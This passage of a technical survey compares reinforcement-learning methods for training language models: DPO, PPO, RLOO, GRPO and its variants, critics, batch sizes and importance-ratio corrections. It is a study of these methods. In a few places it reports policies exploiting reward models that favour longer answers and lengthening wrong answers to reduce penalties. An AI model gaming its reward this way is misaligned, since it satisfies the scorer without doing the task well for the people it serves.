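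| Response | Probability before training | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A, usually preferred | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| B, usually rejected | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| C, not in the data | 0.20 | 0.76 |

With DPO, the policy has learned the comparison, and A is now 7.4 times as likely as B. But it has done so by learning to favor longer answers, and even A, the preferred answer, has lost half its probability to C.

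A policy gradient would sample C three times in four at this point and score it each time, but this exposes the mistake only if the reward model scores C low. If the reward model has learned from other prompts that rambling is bad, the update lowers $\theta$. If it too has learned only that longer is better, it gives B, A and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy in the table is exactly the optimum of the penalised objective.

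*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) argued that DPO is more prone than PPO to favoring responses absent from the preference data. The paper proved that DPO can reach every solution PPO can, plus others, but its example of an additional solution requires an unseen response to have a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax never assigns. A more informative experiment used eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

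### The first large comparison with PPO

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on real tasks. With Llama 2 7B and a dataset of conversations with AI assistants, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap was wider on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, when the starting model had not trained on similar text. PPO's answers were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's 55.4%. First fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. The rate reached 99.9% with four rounds in which the model wrote new responses and a reward model labelled them, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

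Xu and colleagues tested a 34-billion-parameter model on programming-contest problems. It solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. Repeated rounds of DPO reached only 3.2%. The score of zero looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method, because Xu and colleagues describe that model's output as meaningless code.

PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, a basic version cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. In the comparison between PPO and DPO, the methods differed in their loss, the source of the responses and the use of a critic, so the results cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

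### Fresh samples or a different formula?

Online DPO can separate the two. It keeps DPO's loss, but the current policy writes the responses, and a reward model or an answer checker decides which are better. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and with versions of DPO that differed in how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. A checker labelled the answers to mathematics problems, and the same reward model scored all the responses to general requests.

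| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| DPO, responses from the starting model only | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO, writer updated every step | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems. The other two benchmarks test general requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on fresh responses raised DPO's scores by 5.0, 23.4 and 12.2 points. Replacing DPO's loss with GRPO's then changed the scores by −0.6, −3.7 and +3.9 points. In mathematics, updating the model that generated the responses only every 100 steps still gave a score of 58.9%, but the same interval made training unstable on general requests.

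These results come from one model, and some of the gain on general requests may have come from exploiting the reward model, which gave longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues chose their final models by a score that corrected for length, and AlpacaEval's win rate also corrects for length.

For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models in about 240 runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and offline DPO solved 49.1%. The nine-point gap reflects both GRPO's fresh samples and its different formula. With the data held fixed, Li also tried 20 versions of the DPO loss, and none significantly beat the original. On the harder MATH benchmark, five methods, including GRPO and DPO, scored within 0.54 points of one another, so the advantage of online training did not carry over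 to harder problems. Li ran no online methods on the largest model.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports a different result from comparing GRPO with imitation of the model's own correct answers. GRPO led by 10.9 points on a synthetic task, and three rounds of fresh sampling closed only 3.2 points of that gap. Some of the rest may be because GRPO updates constantly, far more often than three times. But the formula may also matter more here, because imitation learns only from correct answers, while DPO and GRPO also make wrong answers less likely.

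### Why do new samples help if no person labels them?

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO would use. It cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and sampling from the policy adds none. Yet Swamy and colleagues found that online training still had an advantage. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts both offline and online, using DPO's loss and the same hyperparameters. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst as a new pair. Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training, whether they used all of the human data or only a fraction.

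They then tested possible explanations for the gap. If extra samples simply made the optimisation easier, adding prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling their number made little difference. Regularisation could not explain the gap either, because both versions used the same kind.

They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn to judge well from fewer comparisons than a policy needs to learn to write well, and online training only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

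The theory also predicts that online training has no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, online training gained only about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a person's summary reappears in the same order. Judging by that measure requires knowing the person's summary, and a writer who knows it can copy it. The two-word result could also be explained by the much smaller number of possible summaries, since a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and fresh samples add less.

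Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how much of the benefit of online training comes from the separate judge alone. They trained a preference model on the original pairs, then trained the policy offline on both the labels and the preference model's predicted probabilities. This raised the average win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 63.3% with ordinary DPO to 68.0%, without any new responses. Three rounds of DPO with fresh samples reached 72.7%, so in this test the separate judge provided half of the online gain.

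Fresh *labels* should help much more. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied online DPO in which an accurate judge compares new responses in every round. As the policy improves, it generates more of the responses that distinguish good policies from the best one, so each batch is more informative than the last. To cut the error by a factor of 10, an offline method may need 100 times as many comparisons, while online DPO needs only a fixed number of additional batches. The proof assumes a simplified policy and labels drawn from people's true preferences, so it does not explain the gains from a reward model trained on old pairs.

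### When is offline training the better choice?

Offline DPO is much cheaper than PPO. PPO usually keeps four networks in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic) and generates text throughout training, while DPO needs only the first two networks. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the cost of PPO at four to eight times that of the simpler methods. It also cites a study by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. Collecting new comparisons may therefore be a better use of a budget than switching to PPO, if they cost less than the extra computation.

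DPO saves the most when each response takes a lot of resources to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent for long research tasks with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of complete trajectories, to avoid running such tasks throughout training.

DPO is known for stable training, but it is less stable when new responses are sampled during training. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly and had to adjust the optimiser to prevent it.

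Online training also depends more on the accuracy of the judge. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the preference labels, the win rate of online DPO fell to 11.3%, against 37.6% for offline DPO. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO also did better, even without added noise. It improved on the starting model and kept its gain, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed close to the starting model's performance. *CroCo* attributes this to online training repeatedly finding features that the reward model overrated, whereas offline training used the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of responses.

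## Does language-model training need a critic?

InstructGPT was trained using PPO with a critic, as OpenAI Five had been. Since 2024, many developers have dropped the critic and instead used methods such as RLOO and GRPO, which compare several responses to the same prompt. Language models can learn this way, but in a comparison of more than 1,200 training runs, a critic usually helped when each update used few responses. With larger batches, the method without a critic generally caught up, though later in longer tasks.

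### The case against critics

Trainers adopted critics because REINFORCE's gradient estimates are noisy. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that this noise is a smaller problem in RLHF. A policy for a game or a robot often starts from random parameters, but RLHF starts from a model that already writes well. At each step, this model puts most of its probability on a few tokens out of tens of thousands, so large, destructive updates are unlikely.

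They also point out that, apart from the KL penalty, only the last token has a reward. They therefore treat the whole response as a single action, so they don't need a prediction at every token.

Dropping the critic also saves memory. PPO keeps up to four networks in memory, and the critic is one of the two it trains. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimate that a 7-billion-parameter critic needs 112 gigabytes, including its optimiser's data.

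Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether lower variance was worth the bias by training Llama 7B with PPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, using four values of GAE's $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

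### RLOO

*REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, samples $k$ responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The baseline adds no bias because it uses only the other responses, which are independent of response $i$. Those responses also come from the current policy, whereas a critic's estimates can lag behind policy updates.

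Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogues, with Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B as the starting models. GPT-4 judged each response against a reference text from the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
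| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO without bootstrapping or clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

A critic used only as a baseline did no better than a running average of past rewards (third and fourth rows). Removing bootstrapping and clipping from PPO closed 2.8 points of its 3.1-point gap to REINFORCE on summaries, and 20.3 of 23.3 points on dialogue with Llama. Since clipping made little difference on its own, bootstrapping probably caused most of the gap.

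The gap for Llama probably exaggerates PPO's weakness. PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO, which suggests the PPO run had gone wrong. RLOO also sampled two or four responses to each prompt, while REINFORCE sampled one, so part of RLOO's lead over REINFORCE came from extra computation. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's evaluations against human judgements.

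RAFT imitates the best of several sampled responses and discards the rest. With Pythia, RLOO earned at least as much reward from two responses per prompt as RAFT did from four. The lower-scoring responses that RAFT discards are useful because the policy can learn to avoid them.

### GRPO and DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, but keeps PPO's clipped ratios. For a group of $G$ responses, every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

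$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and the policy maximises

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_i\big),$$

averaged over the responses in the group, minus a KL penalty. Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$. DeepSeek dropped the critic because it is usually about as large as the policy, and because it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when only the last token has a reward.

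In the method's first test, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. A trained reward model still scored the responses.

DeepSeek then used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, and a program checked most of the answers. In the simplest version of this training, a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. One version of the model, R1-Zero, learned this way without supervised fine-tuning first. Wei and colleagues report that, after R1's success, developers of open models largely abandoned critics, citing their memory use, added complexity and unreliable predictions.

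Checking answers with a rule simplifies training further. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a rule stays reliable however far the policy moves, so trainers can drop the KL penalty and the reference model it requires. The policy is then the only one of PPO's four networks still needed.

Most later evidence on critics comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it may not carry over to training on human preferences. Lambert treats training on checkable tasks, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, as a separate stage from preference tuning.

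### Four responses to one question

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, which is 0 for the correct answer and 1/3 for each wrong one. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four rewards, 0.25, which gives smaller advantages, and then divides them by the standard deviation, 0.433.

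| Method | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| Subtracting the group mean only | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Each advantage in the second row is three quarters of RLOO's. In general the factor is $1 - 1/G$, because each response's own reward is part of the mean. This makes the gradient estimate biased by the usual definition, but Wei and colleagues point out that its average still has exactly the same direction as the true gradient, so a slightly larger step size makes up for the difference.

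GRPO's advantages are 2.3 times those in the second row, but this factor varies by question, so no single step size can correct for it.

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero under any of the three methods. A policy that solves a question 10% of the time gets every answer wrong in 43% of groups of eight, but hardly ever in groups of 64. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO from ByteDance, leaves out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses this variant and explains that the comparison within a group is informative only if its answers differ.

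### Which questions count most?

If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the earlier example of a policy with one logit, the true gradient is $p(1-p)$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its average update in large groups is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The true gradient for a question the policy solves 1% of the time is 4% as large as for one it solves half the time, and GRPO's division raises this to 20%.

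Liu and colleagues call this a *difficulty bias*, since very easy and very hard questions count for more than they should. The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard question then counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on another.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the root mean square of the advantages is 1 in every group with mixed results. Very easy and very hard questions give larger advantages than evenly balanced ones only to answers with the rarer outcome. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), omits this restriction and describes such questions as getting larger advantages.

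The effect is modest when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group of 16 with mixed results, the standard deviation lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by it can favour one group over another by at most a factor of about two. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 questions, each with its own one-parameter policy, and groups of eight. Questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% contributed 17.0% of GRPO's total gradient, compared with 14.3% without the division. Some trainers may prefer to keep the division because it speeds up learning on hard questions.

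GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can cause more trouble when rewards are on a continuous scale. In one of Wei and colleagues' control tasks, Pendulum with 25-step episodes, some starting positions led to almost identical rewards every time. The division magnified the tiny differences between them until they counted as much as large ones, and GRPO did worse than without it. In their other control tasks, the division made almost no difference.

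### Why wrong answers get longer

GRPO also divides each response's total by its length. In the example with four answers, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong answer has 100 tokens, each token gets −0.0058. If it has 1,000 tokens, each gets −0.00058. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the policy can reduce its penalty by making wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, training favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the advantage.

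Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides every response's total by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length. When the responses are sampled from the current policy, Dr. GRPO is the same as RLOO with a different step size.

They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same, so its benefit was fewer wasted tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found this length bias and attributed much of it to training on incorrect responses.

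R1-Zero's responses lengthened throughout training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason and to check its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from the length bias. They also found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify" before any reinforcement learning.

Using a critic does not prevent this problem. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's original objective does not include it. DAPO uses another remedy, dividing by the total number of tokens in all the responses so that every token counts equally.

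### Groups leave fewer prompts

Sampling several responses to each prompt has a cost of its own. If a trainer can afford 1,024 responses per update and samples eight per prompt, the batch covers only 128 prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show that with $B$ responses in total and $m$ per prompt, the variance of the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{W + m D}{B},$$

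where $W$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt, and $D$ is the variance between the average gradients of different prompts. If $W$ is 9 and $D$ is 1, the variance is $10/B$ with one response per prompt and $17/B$ with eight. This assumes an equally good baseline in both cases, but GRPO gets a good baseline only from a large group.

Choi and colleagues avoid both a large group and a separate critic. They use linear regression to predict the baseline from the policy's hidden states, the numbers its network computes while writing. A baseline that depends on the response it applies to would bias the gradient, so they sample two responses to each prompt and predict each one's baseline from the hidden states of the other. With the same amount of computation, two models did better when trained this way than when trained with DAPO across six kinds of task, including mathematics, code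 and logic.

### Credit for single steps

RLOO, GRPO and the method of Choi and colleagues all give every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution to a mathematics problem contains one clever idea and nine routine steps, all ten get equal credit. A critic can, in principle, give more credit to the step that made the solution work.

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate the value of each step without training a critic. Their method, VinePPO, has the policy finish the solution nine times from the end of each reasoning step. The share of correct answers is the estimated value of that point, and a step's advantage is the change in estimated value from its start to its end. This works because the state is the text so far, which the trainer can feed back into the model. VinePPO uses the extra continuations only to estimate values, much like the fast playouts in AlphaGo's search.

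| Point in the solution | Correct continuations out of nine | Estimated value | Advantage of the step just taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2 | 0.22 | – |
| After restating the problem | 2 | 0.22 | 0 |
| After finding the right substitution | 8 | 0.89 | +0.67 |
| After simplifying | 8 | 0.89 | 0 |

In this invented example, VinePPO assigns all the credit to the substitution. The estimates are unbiased, but noisy because they use only nine continuations.

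Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in every case, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder benchmark. The continuations made each update take up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model, and a third with the smaller one.

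The true value of many intermediate steps was measured with 256 continuations each to see what had gone wrong with PPO's critic. When the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps vary more and are less like the critic's training data.

Yet the critic looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. Both findings can be true if much of the variance is between problems. A critic that learns only which problems are easy can explain much of the variance and serve as a decent baseline, but it doesn't help assign credit because it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

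*DeepSeekMath* tested another way to credit individual steps. A reward model scored every reasoning step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards. This method needs no critic, but its reward model must be able to judge unfinished solutions.

### Repairing the critic

PPO's usual settings also work poorly for long responses. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage is about 0.05 for a 60-token reply, which is about the length of RLOO's replies in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues. For a 1,000-token response, the weight is only about $6 \times 10^{-23}$. If the critic is trained on targets with the same $\lambda$, its early predictions are fitted mainly to its own later predictions, including their errors.

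Trainers often initialise the critic as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response nears its end, whatever its quality, which makes ordinary tokens look like improvements.

*VAPO* (ByteDance, 2025) describes several fixes. Before reinforcement learning starts, the trainer keeps the policy fixed, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on their actual rewards until its errors are small. During reinforcement learning, the critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, so it learns from the real outcome. For the policy's advantages, $\lambda$ rises with response length, following the rule $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$ that Wei and colleagues later adopted.

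On the 2024 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 60.4 with VAPO, about 50 with DAPO and only 5 with ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO's low score suggests that critics came out worse in some earlier comparisons because they were badly trained. But VAPO's lead over DAPO does not show how much the critic contributed, because ByteDance also added a loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers and used features of DAPO and GRPO, including several responses per prompt.

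### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Most of these comparisons used a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied it by factors of four. They used IcePop, a variant of policy-gradient training, for the rest of the training objective in every method, so the methods differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. They ran PPO with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. PPO relies most on the critic's predictions at the smallest value.

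Of the study's more than 1,200 runs, 96 trained language models. For mathematics, Qwen 2.5 3B was trained on 10,000 problems, with three runs per setting, and tested on five benchmarks. In the terminal tasks, Qwen 3.5 4B worked as an agent that typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests checked whether it had succeeded. The table gives average test scores.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
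|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led at small batch sizes in both tasks. As batches grew in mathematics, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on the critic and matched the other two. In the terminal tasks, PPO was still up to 5.9 points ahead at 512 responses, and the methods tied only at 2,048. The control tasks followed the same pattern, and GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest batch sizes.

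Unusually, the critics received the reference answer in mathematics and the hidden tests in the terminal tasks, much as AlphaStar's critic received the opponent's observations. This greatly improved their predictions. After the first 100 training steps in mathematics, for example, a critic with the reference answer explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. But the extra information hardly improved the policy, as validation accuracy with the two kinds of critic never differed by more than 0.9 points. Wei and colleagues did not repeat this check for the terminal tasks.

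### Why the methods change places

Wei and colleagues explain the results with their formula for the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient estimate and the true gradient, $c/\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}$. On average, random noise doesn't change the estimate's component along the true gradient, but it makes the estimate longer. It multiplies the average squared length by $1 + \nu/B$, and dividing the component by the length gives the formula.

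Suppose PPO has an alignment $c$ of 0.8 and a noise scale $\nu$ of 100, and GRPO has an alignment of 1.0 and a noise scale of 400. Both of PPO's values are lower because its critic adds bias but reduces noise.

| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2,048 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The methods cross where the two similarities are equal. Squaring both and multiplying out gives

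$$0.64\,\Big(1 + \frac{400}{B}\Big) = 1 + \frac{100}{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{0.64 \times 400 - 100}{1 - 0.64} \approx 433.$$

If PPO relies less on its critic, it might have an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 200. GRPO's similarity then passes PPO's at about 1,650 responses, and is only 0.05 higher even with unlimited responses. This would explain why PPO with a larger $\alpha$ stayed level with GRPO at large batches.

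Longer tasks are noisier, which moves the crossing point to larger batches. In REINFORCE, each action's score averages zero whatever came before it, so the scores are uncorrelated. The expected squared length of their sum is therefore the sum of their expected squared lengths. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If a longer task multiplies both noise scales by four, the methods cross at a batch four times as large, about 1,730 in the first example.

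Measurements in the control tasks fit this account well. Wei and colleagues estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from very large batches and used the formula to predict the similarity at smaller ones, with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on Pendulum.

The formula applies less directly to language models. Wei and colleagues trained them with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update separately, and partly on data from slightly older policies. The formula accounts for neither the optimiser nor the older data. The language models followed the same general pattern, but Wei and colleagues did not use the formula to predict where PPO and GRPO would cross.

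### When is a critic worth its cost?

A critic adds computation to each update but can reduce the number of responses needed. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach about the same accuracy, 32.9%. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic beforehand, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all 50 hours added to this run, PPO would have used only about 40% as much computation as GRPO.

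At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The critic's extra cost then brought no gain in accuracy.

Generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal tasks. The estimates also exclude the cost of the computers that ran the agents' commands, and this cost grows with the number of responses. A critic is therefore most attractive for agents whose attempts are slow or expensive, as long as the batches are fairly small.

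Wei and colleagues did only one training run for each terminal setting. The uncertainty they report for those scores comes from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so it does not measure how much results might vary between training runs. They also used only one starting model for each kind of task and did not vary the size of the critic.

None of their runs used a reward model trained on human preferences. Replies in RLHF are usually much shorter than terminal sessions, and by their account shorter outputs should favour methods without a critic. Ahmadian and colleagues' results also favour such methods, but their comparison included a PPO model that wrote unusually short replies.

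## What goes wrong when the data or the penalty does not match the model being trained?

The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own responses. In large training runs, older weights and separate software usually generate the responses, so each token's probability when sampled differs slightly from its probability under the model being trained. These differences multiply over thousands of tokens, and training can collapse after days of progress. Practical corrections avoid this but leave some bias in the gradient. The KL penalty has a similar problem, because a formula that estimates the divergence correctly can still give the wrong gradient.

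### Old weights and different software

Responses vary widely in length, and a trainer that waits for the longest one leaves many GPUs idle. Many developers therefore train *asynchronously*. Like AlphaStar's actors, some GPUs (the generators) keep producing data while others update the weights. In a common design called PipelineRL, the generators switch to new weights in the middle of a response, so different versions of the model may have written different parts of it. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on an open reasoning model, each training step took more than twice as long without this switching.

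The probabilities would differ even without any delay. Generators run software designed for fast sampling, while the other GPUs run software designed for computing gradients. The two programs round numbers differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. *INTELLECT-3* describes differences large enough to crash training runs after several days. The problem can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, because a tiny rounding difference can change which parts are used.

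Some developers remove one cause of the mismatch. The model in *GLM-5* (2026) selects 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to at each step, and the two programs could select different tokens. Making the selection deterministic solved this.

### Why exact correction fails

In theory, importance ratios would remove the bias, but small differences in token probability between the two policies multiply over a long response. In the earlier example, a response of 1,000 tokens, each 1% more likely under the current policy, had a ratio of about 21,000. In a batch of 512 where every other response has a ratio of 1, this response gets 98% of the total weight.

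Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the damage by the *effective sample size*,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the importance ratio of response $i$. If all the ratios are equal, the effective size is 512. With one ratio of 21,000, it is 1.05.

The effective size also shrinks when the token ratios vary in both directions. If their logarithms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective share of a large batch of $T$-token responses is about $e^{-0.0025\,T}$. This is 78% for 100 tokens, 8% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 4,000.

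Huang and colleagues also estimated the effective share when there was no delay between sampling and training. It was about 100% for mathematics problems with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, but 55% for a task that used tools and had responses of up to 12,288 tokens.

PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio instead of by the product of all the tokens' ratios. The estimate varies much less, but it is biased because it does not correct for the older policy having written the text before each token.

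### Four ways to limit the ratios

*Truncated importance sampling* replaces each ratio $w$ with $\min(w, c)$, as V-trace did for AlphaStar. The cap $c$ can apply to whole responses or to single tokens. The cap adds bias because responses or tokens that have become much more likely count for less than they should. Huang and colleagues tested caps of 2 and 8 while training Qwen2 1.5B on school mathematics problems with data up to 12 updates old. A cap of 8 on whole responses delayed collapse the longest but did not prevent it.

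*IcePop* discards tokens with extreme ratios instead of capping them:

$$\mathcal{M}(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } \alpha \le \rho \le \beta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An extreme ratio may be a numerical error, and capping the ratio still lets the error affect the update. Discarding tokens with extreme ratios prevents this, but the policy then learns nothing from tokens whose probability really has changed a lot.

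*Every Step Evolves* (2025) tested IcePop on Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, keeping ratios between 0.5 and 5. The score on the 2025 AIME rose by more than 14% from a base of 63%, and IcePop's relative lead over truncated importance sampling grew to about 6%. On Ring-1T, which has a trillion parameters, ordinary GRPO became unstable as the gap between the two programs grew, and IcePop largely prevented this.

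*INTELLECT-3* also uses masking, and discards a whole response if any token's ratio is below 0.00001. Wei and colleagues applied IcePop's mask to a single ratio that covers both old weights and different software. *InftyThink+* (2026) instead puts the mask in front of PPO's clipped term, so the mask handles the software mismatch and clipping limits the change in the policy. This resembles the separation that Hilton and colleagues made in PPO. KPop, a later method cited in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses an adaptive masking range.

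*Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/T_i}.$$

GSPO then applies PPO's clipping to the whole response, maximising the average of $\min\big(s_i \hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely, $s_i$ is 1.01, whereas the product of the token ratios is about 21,000. GSPO therefore hardly corrects for the change in the policy, and its main effect is to leave some responses out of the update.

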